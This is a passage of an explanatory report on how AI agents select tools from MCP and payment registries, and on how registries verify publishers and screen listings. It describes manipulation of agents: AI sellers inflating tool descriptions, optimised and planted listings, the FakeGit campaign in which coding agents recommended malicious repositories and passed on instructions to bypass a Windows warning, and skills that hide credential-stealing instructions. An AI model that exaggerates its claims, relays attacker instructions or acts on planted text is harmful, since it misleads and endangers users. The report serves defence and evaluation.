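Descriptions can become useless even without an attacker. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two small markets from real data-collection tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. They first ran every tool on every product or account to learn which tools could answer each of the 360 questions in a market. AI sellers then rewrote the descriptions over 19 rounds, instructed only to get their tools chosen more often. The instruction neither encouraged nor forbade exaggeration.

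The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the tools' descriptions, without publisher names, prices or usage figures. The researchers tried five models as sellers. With all five, the claims in the descriptions grew, and came to include data that the tools usually failed to return.

With four of the seller models, this did buyers little harm. Fuller lists of what a tool returns often helped them choose, even when some of the details were wrong. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied their most popular rivals until the descriptions looked much the same, and buyers chose the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. Their success rate fell from 77% to 40% on Instagram questions and from 89% to about 30% on Amazon questions, barely above the 28% expected from random choice.

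In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions asking them to claim only what their tools return made the problem mild. A registry can't rely on that sentence being there, because the publisher writes the seller's instructions.

Every currency service the importer's agent considers has a reason to claim that it covers historical rates for the zloty. If all five listings include that claim, it no longer helps the agent choose, and the order of the search results may determine which service it uses. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) compares unverifiable descriptions in registries generally to the used-car problem in economics, where buyers who can't judge quality stop rewarding it.

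### FakeGit and AgentBaiting

Experiments with planted tools show what could happen, and the FakeGit campaign provides evidence from real malware. It disguised hundreds of GitHub repositories as skills and MCP servers. Island, which sells a web browser for companies, asked Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to find tools without giving them any links, and all three turned up malicious repositories from the campaign. Island calls this AgentBaiting. The attacker leaves a convincing project where an agent will find it, and the agent passes the attacker's installation instructions to its user.

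Claude Code's task was to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. It opened two repositories that seemed to fit, one legitimate and one malicious, and recommended the legitimate one. But it also presented the malicious one as a usable alternative and repeated its instructions, which included clicking past a Windows security warning. In other runs it examined the malicious repository more closely, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

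Gemini and ChatGPT each had to find a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini put a malicious repository first. ChatGPT listed the same repository among three options and called it the best place to start.

Island doesn't say how many times it ran each request, so these cases don't give a failure rate. The requests may also have favoured the attacker, since an unusual tool has few honest rivals, and in the x402 experiment, planted listings did best in sparse categories. The refusals still show that the agent could recognise the danger when it looked at the files, and that it didn't always look. In the examples Island published, the user would still have had to run the download, but an agent with permission to install software could run it without giving the user that chance to stop.

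Island also found more than 600 listings for the campaign's repositories on public registries including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. It couldn't tell whether the registries had indexed them automatically or someone had submitted them. Some registries reproduced a repository's instructions, including the link to the malware. An agent that found the repository on GitHub and then checked a registry could read the attacker's text again and mistake it for independent confirmation. Island advises against treating a listing as a sign of legitimacy.

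### Rewriting the descriptions

One defence is to take the wording out of the publisher's hands. A registry or host can have a model rewrite every description in neutral language before the agent sees it. Sneh and colleagues tested this against their own attack and against the stock sentences of praise. Averaged across their six models, the target tool won these shares, where 20% would be an even split:

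| Attack | No defence | Descriptions rewritten | Descriptions rewritten, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised name and description | 55.7% | 39.4% | 48.5% |
| Stock sentences of praise | 65.0% | 27.5% | Not tested |

Rewriting removed most of the advantage gained by plain boasting but only about half of that gained by optimised text. An attacker who practised against the defence regained more than half of the lost advantage. This may be partly because the rewriting did not change tool names. In a separate check, two tools that were identical except for a "1" or "2" at the end of their names had very different selection rates.

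Neutral wording also doesn't remove false statements. If Halvorsen's description falsely claims that its rates come directly from a central bank, an accurate paraphrase will repeat the claim. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) proposes that platforms write their own summaries of skills from the underlying documentation, in a standard form that makes competing skills easier to compare. It calls this a partial remedy, because the summaries can repeat invented abilities from the documentation, and heavy rewriting can erase real differences between skills.

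A tool's code is a better source than its documentation, since the publisher has to make the code work. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) describes a system that generates a tool's description from its implementation. In one test, the researchers took a tool from each of 12 MCP servers, weakened the security checks in a copy, and let an agent choose between the copy and the original. With descriptions generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent picked the weakened copy 32.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. Another model's descriptions focused more on what the tools could do and made the missing checks less apparent.

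A registry could do this for fx-lite but not for Kestrel or Halvorsen, whose code it can't see.

### Filtering odd text

Sneh and colleagues found that another defence, rejecting unnatural-looking descriptions by their perplexity, didn't work against these attacks. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and garbled or machine-optimised text often scores high. The manipulated descriptions, however, scored slightly lower on average than the originals, and the two ranges overlapped almost completely, so a filter strict enough to catch the attacks would also have rejected normal writing. The manipulated descriptions were usually much longer, so length and perplexity together might separate the two groups, but a publisher who knew of such a filter could write shorter descriptions.

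Dai and colleagues made low perplexity one of the attacker's goals, so that perplexity filters would not catch the attack. They also tried a detector for planted instructions, but it flagged every harmless description in their test because those descriptions also contain instruction-like text.

Filters do no better at the retrieval stage. Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against 100 planted listings, which accounted for 84.8% of choices without any defence. A filter for planted instructions left that figure unchanged because the listings contained none. Removing near-duplicates reduced it only to 83.6% because the planted descriptions all differed.

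### Ranking on evidence from outside the listing

The more effective defences used information that the publisher hadn't written. One of the six defences ranked listings by a score that was 70% closeness to the request and 30% reputation, with honest tools given a reputation of 1 and planted tools 0.3. This reduced the attacker's share of choices from 84.8% to 68.8%, a modest gain given that the test assumed planted tools already had poor reputations.

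Under those weights, a planted listing outranks an honest one if its closeness score is more than 0.3 higher. If Kestrel scores 0.45 for closeness to a request and a planted rival scores 0.80 (both invented figures), Kestrel's total is 0.615 and the rival's is 0.65, so the rival ranks first. If Kestrel rewrote its description to match the request better and scored 0.55, it would win with a total of 0.685. Honest publishers' descriptions often have room for such improvement. A study cited in *Advertising to Agents* examined 856 MCP tools and found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of their descriptions. A registry could give reputation more weight, but that would also lower the ranking of honest newcomers.

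Limiting each publisher to two places on the shortlist worked best. It reduced the attacker's share to 41.4%, close to the 40% expected by chance with two places out of five, and left no shortlist made up entirely of planted tools.

Tang and colleagues propose another kind of outside evidence. A platform that runs tools for its users could record what the tools return and show that record beside each description. An agent could then see that a service advertised as providing historical zloty rates had returned none. Tang and colleagues didn't test the idea. A registry that only stores listings doesn't receive the results of calls, so it would have to gather the evidence some other way.

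The limit on places per publisher needs no such data, but in the test all the planted listings came from one account. In the x402 experiment each planted listing had its own domain, so such a limit would have missed them. On many open registries, anyone can create a new identity with a free GitHub account or a cheap domain, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the registry checks who is publishing.

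## Deciding what may be listed and verifying who publishes it

Before a registry runs any scanner, its operator has to decide which services may appear and what proof of identity a publisher must give.

### Open, automatic and curated listing

Under the official MCP Registry's moderation policy, maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They keep servers that are buggy, duplicate others or have security vulnerabilities, and they advise users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The policy's examples of illegal content include copyright violations but not trademark misuse, so it is unclear whether maintainers would remove a server whose only fault was using a bank's name without permission.

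Some catalogues of paid APIs require even less. Coinbase's x402 Bazaar lists a service after its first payment, and Binance, another crypto exchange, does much the same. According to Binance's *B402 Bazaar*, a paid API typically appears 30 to 60 seconds after the first confirmed payment that includes a description of it, and a later payment can replace that description. A seller could presumably make the first payment from a second wallet, so it doesn't prove that anyone else has paid for the service.

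Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, reviews each service before adding it to its Agent Marketplace, which lists more than 600. It also keeps checking sellers' wallets against sanctions lists and removes services that stop responding. Sanctions screening helps customers avoid paying people they can't legally pay, but it won't catch a thief with a new wallet that isn't on any sanctions list yet.

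GitHub, which makes the AI coding assistant Copilot, runs its own MCP registry. To request inclusion, a publisher first lists a server in the official registry and then emails GitHub, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. The official registry's maintainers rely on downstream registries for closer moderation and name GitHub's as an example.

| Registry | How a service gets in | What the operator checks | What could still get through |
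|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | The publisher logs in and submits a listing | Control of the account or domain in the name | A working service that misuses a brand or returns false data |
| Coinbase and Binance catalogues | Automatically, after a first payment | That the payment settled and the description has a valid format | Almost any paid API |
| Circle's Agent Marketplace | The seller applies and Circle approves | Circle's own review, sanctions lists, whether the service responds | A responsive service with bad data, if the review misses it |
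| GitHub's MCP registry | An official listing, then a request by email | GitHub's own decision, on top of the official checks | Whatever GitHub's staff misjudge |

### Openness against curation

The case for openness in the documentation of Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is that a central directory can become a bottleneck and its operator a gatekeeper. ARD is the specification under which organisations publish catalogues of tools on their own domains. StackOne counted about 23,700 servers in the official registry in August. Reviewing each one for twenty minutes would take 7,900 hours, more than four years for one full-time employee, and many publishers would have released new versions by then. A gatekeeper may also have its own products and little reason to hurry a rival's application. Formal review also tends to favour companies with paperwork, but fx-lite's author may have a good service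 without having a company.

Curation makes bulk attacks harder. Jawad and Brunel's attacker needed an average of 145 planted listings to dominate the searches for one kind of task. On an open registry, the attacker has to do little more than upload them. On a curated one, all 145 have to get past a reviewer, who would probably become suspicious after seeing many currency converters from an unknown publisher. Even a fairly careless review can therefore disrupt the attack. Review is much less effective against a single well-made listing, and ClawHub's automatic checks let several harmful skills through.

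ARD's designers want publishing to be open, but trust comes "from the curation of the registry, not from the protocol", according to Agentic Resource Discovery's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The MCP project divides the work similarly, with one open registry upstream and selective ones downstream. This seems a sensible compromise as long as agents read only the selective registries. The automatic payment catalogues are an exception, because agents search them directly and then spend money, even though these catalogues have the lightest admission checks in the table. A company that gives its agent a wallet should therefore use them only as a source of candidates for its own approved list.

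### Three ways to prove a namespace

The official MCP Registry offers three ways to log in, and the login method determines what name a publisher may use. Its authentication guide gives the steps.

With GitHub login, the publisher runs the registry's command-line tool, follows a link to GitHub and enters a short code. GitHub confirms the account, and the registry grants the matching `io.github` namespace. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have published a server in the organisation's name or overwritten an existing one.

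A company that wants its own domain in the name can use a DNS record. DNS is the internet's system for looking up domain names, and normally only a domain's owner, or someone the owner trusts, can edit its records. For Kestrel, the process would be:

1. Kestrel generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a text record on its domain.
3. At login, the registry's tool signs the current time with the private key.
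4. The registry looks up the record and checks the signature against the public key. If they match, Kestrel may publish under its domain.

The HTTP method uses the same keys, but the publisher puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on its website. The registry fetches the file and does not follow redirects to other sites.

| Method | What it proves | Who else might pass |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub login | The publisher controls the GitHub account | Someone who has stolen the account or an access token |
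| DNS record | The publisher holds a key that someone with access to the domain's DNS put there | A former employee who kept the private key |
| HTTP file | The publisher holds a key that someone with access to the website put there | A web agency, or an intruder who can write to that address |

Companies can easily overlook the risk from former employees. The registry tries every valid key it finds on a company's domain, so adding a new key does not lock out someone who has the old one. The company also has to delete the old record.

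For a package, the registry also checks that the code belongs with the listing. According to the MCP Registry's publishing guide, an npm package must contain a field, `mcpName`, with the server's exact name in the registry. This prevents a stranger from listing someone else's popular package as their own. But the stranger can still copy the code into a new package and put any name they control in the field, as the attackers who copied the Oura server could have done.

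### Why a lookalike name passes

Suppose Halvorsen Bank owns `halvorsenbank.example` and a fraudster buys `halvorsen-bank.example`. The fraudster generates keys, adds the DNS record and logs in. The registry has to grant the name because the fraudster owns that domain. Namespace verification only checks whether the publisher controls the name they asked for. It doesn't use a list of which domain belongs to which bank, so it can't check whether the name belongs to the bank users have in mind.

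The certificates that secure ordinary websites have the same limit. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala et al., 2026) gives the example of a company's payment agent that is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker has registered a similar domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. The most common kind of certificate proves only control of the domain, so the agent can't tell the attacker from the supplier. For stricter certificates, the issuer also checks the organisation, but few operators use them for services that programs call.

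Package names are even easier to imitate because developers add "mcp" to them in many ways. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, looked for npm packages whose names differed only in such additions, such as `package-mcp` and `package-mcp-server`. They found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers. Most of these developers may be honest and have built connectors for the same product, but the names reveal little about who wrote the code, and an attacker's package would look normal among them.

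A registry can run much the same comparison whenever someone submits a listing. Its software would strip out hyphens and additions such as `mcp` and `server`, then compare what remains with existing names and a list of well-known brands. Matches should go to a human reviewer rather than be rejected automatically, since many will be innocent. Namespace verification helps the reviewer by showing that the new `halvorsenbank` comes from a different domain than the bank's own website.

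### Accounts that change hands

A publisher can pass every check and later abandon the account. Li and Gao measured how often someone else could take over such an account. In late June and early July 2025, they collected 67,057 servers from six registries. Two of them, npm and Smithery, store packages or server files themselves, while the other four mostly link to code on GitHub.

If a developer deletes a GitHub account, GitHub makes the username available again after 90 days. An attacker can then take the name and recreate the old repository, and every registry that still links to it will send users to the attacker's code. If a developer renames an account, the old username becomes available, and GitHub redirects old links to the new address. But if an attacker claims the old username and creates a repository with the same name, those links lead to the attacker's repository instead.

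| Registry | Links that no longer worked | Openings from deleted accounts | Openings from renamed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 6.75% | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 3.30% | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 0.18% | 5 | 155 |
| PulseMCP | 0.14% | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 212 | 304 |

MCP Store had very few dead links but the most listings exposed by renamed accounts. A link checker finds deleted accounts because their links fail, but it misses renamed ones because their old links still redirect. A registry therefore also has to check whether a link leads to a different account from the one in its records. In 139 of the renamed cases, a server with the same name also appeared under the developer's new account, so users might choose the old, exposed listing by mistake.

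The 516 openings amount to about 1% of the listings in these four registries. Li and Gao did not register any of the usernames, so they counted possible takeovers rather than actual ones. They treated every missing account as available, which may slightly overstate the total, since some developers could have deleted theirs within the previous 90 days. They also give no usage figures, so it is unclear how many people a takeover could affect, which could range from none for a server nobody installs to thousands for a popular one.

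Li and Gao found a faster route to a takeover on mcp.so, which lets developers post examples of how to configure their servers. Developers had mistakenly pasted nine GitHub access tokens into the 5,659 examples, and five still worked in July 2025. Such a token can let a thief edit the developer's public repositories and add harmful instructions to a genuine server's tool descriptions. Li and Gao reported the tokens to mcp.so and received no reply, but when they collected the data again, they found only one token, which had expired. They used a program called gitleaks to find the tokens, and a registry could run the same kind of scan before it publishes a listing.

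Nobody seems to have repeated the takeover count since, and the official MCP Registry opened two months after the data collection, so its exposure is unknown. GitHub login wouldn't necessarily protect it, because a person who takes over an abandoned username gets a valid login under that name. However, GitHub gives each account a permanent number, which a new owner of the name does not inherit. A registry that stores this number and compares it at each login would detect the change.

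### Flaws in the registry's own software

The checks also depend on the code that carries them out. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes four vulnerabilities in the MCP Registry's software:

- The registry sometimes skipped the ownership check for container packages, the kind that Docker Hub stores. If the package store refused a request because it had received too many, the registry accepted the listing anyway.
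- A GitHub login token issued for one copy of the registry also worked on others. Whoever ran a malicious or hacked copy could reuse a visitor's token to publish under that visitor's name elsewhere.
- A publisher could hide a script in a listing's website address, and the script could run in the browsers of people who viewed the catalogue.
- During the HTTP check, a publisher could make the registry contact some addresses on private networks that it was supposed to refuse.

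The skipped check is the most instructive. For every other type of package, the software refused the listing when a request failed. A check that passes when it can't run gives no protection during heavy traffic, which an attacker can wait for or try to cause. Anyone assessing a registry should ask what happens when each outside service it relies on is unavailable.

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the official maintainers do not support copies of the registry's code. A company that has made its own copy therefore has to watch for these advisories and fix that copy itself.

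### Publisher binding in Agentic Resource Discovery

In MCP, a publisher proves that it controls its domain to one central registry, whereas under ARD the proof has to work for any registry that finds the publisher's catalogue. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub, published the ARD draft in June, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*.

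If Kestrel owned `kestrel.example`, it would put a catalogue file at a standard address on that domain and give its service an identifier such as `urn:air:kestrel.example:fx:rates`. A registry that reads the file must confirm that the file is hosted on `kestrel.example` or that a cryptographic proof ties it to that domain. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, gives the example of a stranger who claims to publish a tax agent for google.com. The registry takes the domain from the identifier and looks for proof issued by Google. The stranger has none, so the registry rejects the entry.

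Publishers can add a "trust manifest", which gives a verifiable identity and can link to evidence such as security audits. They can also sign it, but a signature may add less than it appears to. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that many publishers would keep the signing key's public half on the same website as the catalogue. An intruder who can alter the catalogue could then also replace the key, so that a forged signature verifies. The signature also covers only the trust manifest, so an intruder could change the address of Kestrel's rate service in the catalogue without invalidating the signature. For the signature to be useful, the key has to come from somewhere the intruder can't reach, and the registry has to verify the service's address separately.

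The scheme suits companies with their own domains better than individuals. In the early draft, a developer called Alice publishes a skill from GitHub, and its identifier gives `github.com` as the publisher. GitHub didn't write the skill, and millions of other people have accounts there. A registry would also need to verify Alice's account, because the domain shows only that the skill came from someone on GitHub.

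A service can also appear in a registry without its owner's involvement. In *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider*, the developer of 0xinsider, a market-data service, describes publishing nine catalogue entries and then searching for them in a registry run by ora.ai. The registry returned entries that ora.ai had written, with `ora.ai` as the publisher. The identifiers correctly showed who wrote the entries, but an agent that noticed only the brand name could easily assume that 0xinsider had written them.

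The same developer's firewall had been blocking registries' requests because they didn't look like they came from a person's browser. Firewalls also cause failures in the MCP Registry's HTTP check. A registry that rejects a publisher should therefore report the exact error, since the publisher may be honest and unaware of the problem.

Very few organisations use ARD so far. At the end of July, API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) found catalogues on nine publishers' sites among 37,751 reachable domains. Four passed ARD's official test, but none met the full requirements. Two of the five failures came from identifiers in a format that ARD had specified and later changed. The current version, 0.91, dates from 26 August and is still a proposal, according to Agentic Resource Discovery's *ARD Specification*. A registry can give credit for a valid ARD entry, but requiring one would leave it with almost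 nothing to list.

### Certificates and a public log in the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) also starts from domain names, and adds certificates and a permanent public record. It covers MCP servers as well as agents. In the April draft by Courtney and colleagues, Kestrel would register as follows:

1. Kestrel submits its domain, a version number, at least one address where the service runs, and a request for a certificate.
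2. A registration authority, the organisation that handles applications, has Kestrel prove control of the domain. The proof uses the same automated method by which many websites get their certificates.
3. Kestrel receives an identity certificate that names the exact version, for example `ans://v1.0.0.rates.kestrel.example`. It also needs an ordinary website certificate for the domain.
4. The registration authority records the registration in a transparency log. Anyone can read the log, and its structure lets outsiders detect it if the operator deletes or rewrites an entry.

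A client can then choose how much to check before it connects. The basic level relies on certificates alone. The middle level also checks certificate details that the publisher has put in DNS, and the highest level adds a check of the log. The basic level may be enough for a rate lookup that costs a tenth of a cent, while a $50,000 transfer justifies the highest.

ANS handles ownership changes more thoroughly than the registries Li and Gao studied. The registration authority repeats the domain check at every renewal and new version, and a monitoring service checks for changes in the domain's registered owner. If a new owner takes over, the authority must revoke the old registration.

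The log proves which version a publisher declared and when, and the monitoring service compares the log with the publisher's DNS records and published description. Neither can show what code is running on Kestrel's computers, so if Kestrel changed its software and kept the old version number, every certificate would still be valid.

ANS doesn't prevent lookalikes either. The owner of `halvorsen-bank.example` could complete all four steps, although the registration would appear in a public log, which the real bank could search for names similar to its own. ANS also has an optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a registered organisation. But these codes are public, so a fraudster could copy the bank's. The code helps only if someone has confirmed that the organisation it identifies authorised the registration.

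The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, took in ANS on 10 November with support from eleven organisations. Three of the five members of its first steering committee come from GoDaddy, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. GoDaddy sells domain names and would benefit from a system in which every agent needs one. The committee must hold an election within twelve months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats. The specifications are still drafts, according to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, so a registry that adopts ANS now should expect to change its software later.

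### The right to a brand, data or an API

*The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* points out that control of a domain's DNS doesn't by itself prove legal authority or permission to act for someone else. A registry has to look elsewhere for that evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what the publisher is using that belongs to someone else.

If a listing uses a brand's name, the registry should confirm with the brand's owner that the publisher is authorised, using contact details from the owner's website and never from the listing. If Halvorsen Bank did hire a contractor to build its currency service, the simplest solution is for the bank to publish the listing under its own domain. Otherwise, it could post a statement on its website naming the contractor's account. ANS formalises this kind of authorisation by having a company issue a signed digital credential that allows a platform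 to register on its behalf.

Some uses of a brand need no partnership. For example, a developer may write a useful connector for a bank's public API and mention the bank to explain what the connector does. The registry can accept this if the listing is labeled "unofficial" and the connector's name doesn't suggest that the bank published it. A blanket ban on brand names would remove many legitimate connectors.

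Data needs a different approach because the listing may not name the owner. The registry should ask Kestrel where its rates come from. If they come from a central bank, the reuse terms may be public. If they come from a commercial supplier, Kestrel needs a licence that lets it pass the data on to customers. A licence for internal use may not allow this. The reviewer should check that the licence names the same company as the listing and is still in force. If the contract is confidential and Kestrel refuses to share it, a short letter from the supplier would do. A security audit is no substitute because it examines how Kestrel protects data and provides little evidence of its right to sell it.

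When a service relies on someone else's API, a good test is whose key it uses. For example, fx-lite might fetch its rates from a commercial API. Users who enter their own keys each have their own agreement with the supplier. But if every request goes through the author's key, the author is reselling access, and the supplier's terms have to allow it.

These checks take too long to apply to every listing in a large registry. A registry could reserve them for listings that have a known brand in their name, charge for data, or have drawn a complaint. The importer has only five candidates and can check them all.

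### An admission checklist for the currency services

The importer's company registry could put these questions to each candidate:

1. Has the publisher proved control of the account or domain in the name?
2. Without additions such as `-mcp`, does the name resemble another service or a known brand?
3. Does the package or server address belong to the same publisher?
4. Do the links still lead to the original account, and has the account or domain changed owner?
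5. Has the publisher left a password or access token in the listing or its examples?
6. Can the publisher show a right to the brand, data and APIs it uses?
7. Is there a named person or company that the importer can contact and, if necessary, hold responsible?

The answers below are invented, like the services.

| Candidate | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel Rates | A valid DNS proof, a server on the same domain, and a letter from the data supplier that permits resale | Send on for testing |
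| fx-lite | A valid GitHub login, a matching npm package, rates from a central bank's public feed, and an author who answers email | Send on for a code review, marked as an individual's project |
| Halvorsen Bank FX | A valid login to a personal account. The bank, reached through its own website, has never heard of the service | Reject |
| PennyRate | A working payment address that appears on no sanctions list, but no domain, company or contact | Hold until the owner comes forward |
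| invoice-fx | A link that redirects from an old username, and a live access token in the example settings | Hold, and ask the author to cancel the token and update the link |

Halvorsen Bank FX and fx-lite both passed the login check, and only the call to the bank exposed the false claim. A hold is fairer than a rejection for invoice-fx, because its author may only have changed a username and pasted in the wrong settings. But the importer shouldn't install the skill during the hold, because anyone who claims the old username or finds the token could change what the skill does.

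## Screening code, instructions and tool descriptions

A publisher can prove control of a name and still submit malware, so the registry next has to examine the submission. Two of the importer's candidates, fx-lite and Kestrel Rates, have passed the identity checks. The registry can read fx-lite's code, but Kestrel Rates keeps its code on its own computers.

Screening usually starts with quick automated checks and ends with human review. The later stages take more work per listing, so a registry may reserve them for listings that are still in doubt after the earlier ones.

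### The stages of a screening pipeline

The pipeline starts by checking for signatures, which are records of known malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ClawHub marketplace uses VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files past about seventy antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses. If someone had put a known password stealer into fx-lite, this check would probably find it. It often misses malware that nobody has reported yet, and it has no signature to match when the harm comes from an English sentence telling the agent what to do.

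Static code analysis examines a program without running it. It uses rules to flag risky operations, such as running system commands or reading stored passwords, but harmless programs do these things too. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of rules for YARA, a common pattern-matching tool, on 140 skills. The harmless skills triggered an average of 106 alerts each and the malicious ones 60, so a reviewer can't judge danger by counting alerts.

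A language model can then read the instructions, tool descriptions and code together and judge whether they fit the service's stated purpose. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a troubleshooting skill whose instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report. A settings file adds the user's cloud password to the report, and a script uploads it. The theft becomes clear only when a reader connects the three files. But a model can accept a false explanation, and text inside the listing can influence its verdict. The model that reads submissions should therefore have no tools and no power to publish.

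In a trial run, the registry installs the service on an isolated machine with fake passwords, gives it an ordinary task and records what it does. When fx-lite converts a currency, the record should show a connection to the central bank's feed and little else. The trial shows how the service actually behaves, but only for the inputs tested and the few minutes it runs. Liu and colleagues' one-minute trials ended before many suspicious triggers had activated.

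Finally, a person weighs the evidence, and the publisher can appeal. A reviewer can do things the software can't, such as ask fx-lite's author why the program reads a particular file. But reviewers are slow and sometimes disagree.

### Recall and false positives in MalSkillBench

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine skill scanners, in twelve configurations, on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real attacks on ClawHub, 27 came from the scanners' own test files, and an AI model wrote the other 3,214 by adding attacks to ordinary skills. Guo and colleagues ran each AI-written skill in isolation and kept it only if the system logs or a second model confirmed the intended attack. Two researchers then checked 300 of them and agreed with every label.

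Recall is the share of malicious items that a scanner flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Five of the results show the range:

| Scanner | Recall, all malicious skills | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 | Recall, 703 real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) | 74.0% |
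| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) | 98.2% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) | At least 92% |

The last figure for Sentry is a minimum, calculated from its results on the four most common kinds of real attack.

Guo and colleagues call AI-Infra-Guard the most balanced of these scanners. It caught about 99% of the attacks that used code but only 74.8% of those that relied entirely on instructions. It caught only 35.8% of the skills that make an agent give biased or false answers, because their instructions can look much like those of a harmless skill.

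VirusTotal's four false positives probably understate how often it flags harmless skills. The harmless skills tested were the most downloaded on ClawHub and had already passed that marketplace's screening, which includes VirusTotal. Of the skills that the marketplace judged clean in Koc and colleagues' later snapshot of ClawHub, VirusTotal marked 4.4% as suspicious or malicious.

### Why the rankings changed on real attacks

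When Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 real attacks, VirusTotal's recall rose by 66 percentage points and AI-Infra-Guard's fell by almost 13. The real attacks were a very different mix from the generated ones. The generated skills covered 108 combinations of method, aim and hiding place in roughly equal numbers. Of the real skills, 609 delivered malware, nearly all by telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of the 703.

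VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered that kind of malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole passwords directly and 3 of the 18 that sent out other data. Snyk's scanner checks a skill's declared dependencies and installation steps, so it also did well against fake prerequisites. AI-Infra-Guard did worse because many of these skills contained little more than a short description and the name of a fake package, which gave its language model little to assess.

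A registry choosing a scanner should compare recall for each kind of attack and give more weight to the kinds it expects, because neither ranking suits every registry. The real attacks show what ClawHub faced during one large campaign. The full set shows what might get through if attackers change their methods, but its even mix doesn't reflect how often each kind of attack occurs.

Scanners trained on examples can also be less accurate on skills from other sources. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 9,740 skills from public collections and trained simple text classifiers on them. The best classifier did well on new skills from the collections it had trained on. On skills from other collections, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. A vendor's test result may therefore be a poor guide to how well its scanner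 will work on a registry whose listings differ from the vendor's examples.

### False alarms when malicious listings are rare

About half the skills in MalSkillBench are malicious. In a real registry the share is far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. If *p* is the share of listings that are malicious, *r* the scanner's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

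*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a registry has 10,000 listings, of which 100 (1%) are malicious. AI-Infra-Guard would catch about 87 of them, but it would also flag about 1,535 (15.5%) of the 9,900 harmless listings. Only about 5% of the listings it flagged would be malicious. The table repeats the calculation for VirusTotal and for a registry where 0.16% of listings are malicious, the share Liu and colleagues confirmed in their two registries.

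| Malicious share | Scanner | Malicious listings caught | Harmless listings flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | AI-Infra-Guard | 87 of 100 | 1,535 | About 5% |
| 1% | VirusTotal | 22 of 100 | 10 | About 69% |
| 0.16% | AI-Infra-Guard | 14 of 16 | 1,548 | About 0.9% |
| 0.16% | VirusTotal | 3 of 16 | 10 | About 26% |

If 0.16% of listings are malicious, a reviewer would have to check more than a hundred of AI-Infra-Guard's alarms for each malicious listing. Most people would pay less attention to new alarms after the first fifty false ones.

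These results depend heavily on the false-positive rates, which may differ a lot between registries. If VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of harmless listings, as in the ClawHub snapshot, it would produce about 440 false alarms at the 1% share instead of 10, and only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. AI-Infra-Guard might do better elsewhere than it did on ClawHub's most popular skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills but in at most 16% of those from three other sources, and a scanner has less to flag in a skill without scripts.

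MalSkills, a scanner built by Wang and colleagues, performed very differently in testing and on real registries. It traces how data moves between a skill's files before a language model judges the result. In a test on 200 skills, half of them malicious, it caught 92% of the malicious ones and flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven registries, where a 5% false-positive rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms. It flagged only 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them (65%) as malicious. Its recall may also have been lower than in the test, since nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

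A registry should measure its scanner's false positives on its own listings before deciding how many reviewers it needs. It can run the scanner on a few hundred randomly chosen listings and have people check the alarms.

### What a trial run adds

The quick checks produce so many false alarms that a registry needs a better way to sort the alerts. In November 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues tested whether a trial run could help. An AI agent spent up to five minutes with each skill in an isolated container, trying the safe parts and recording any instruction it refused to carry out. Monitoring software logged the programs, files and network connections involved. A group of language models then gave a verdict based on different combinations of evidence. The test set had 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills not used during development.

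| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's files | 54 | 21 |
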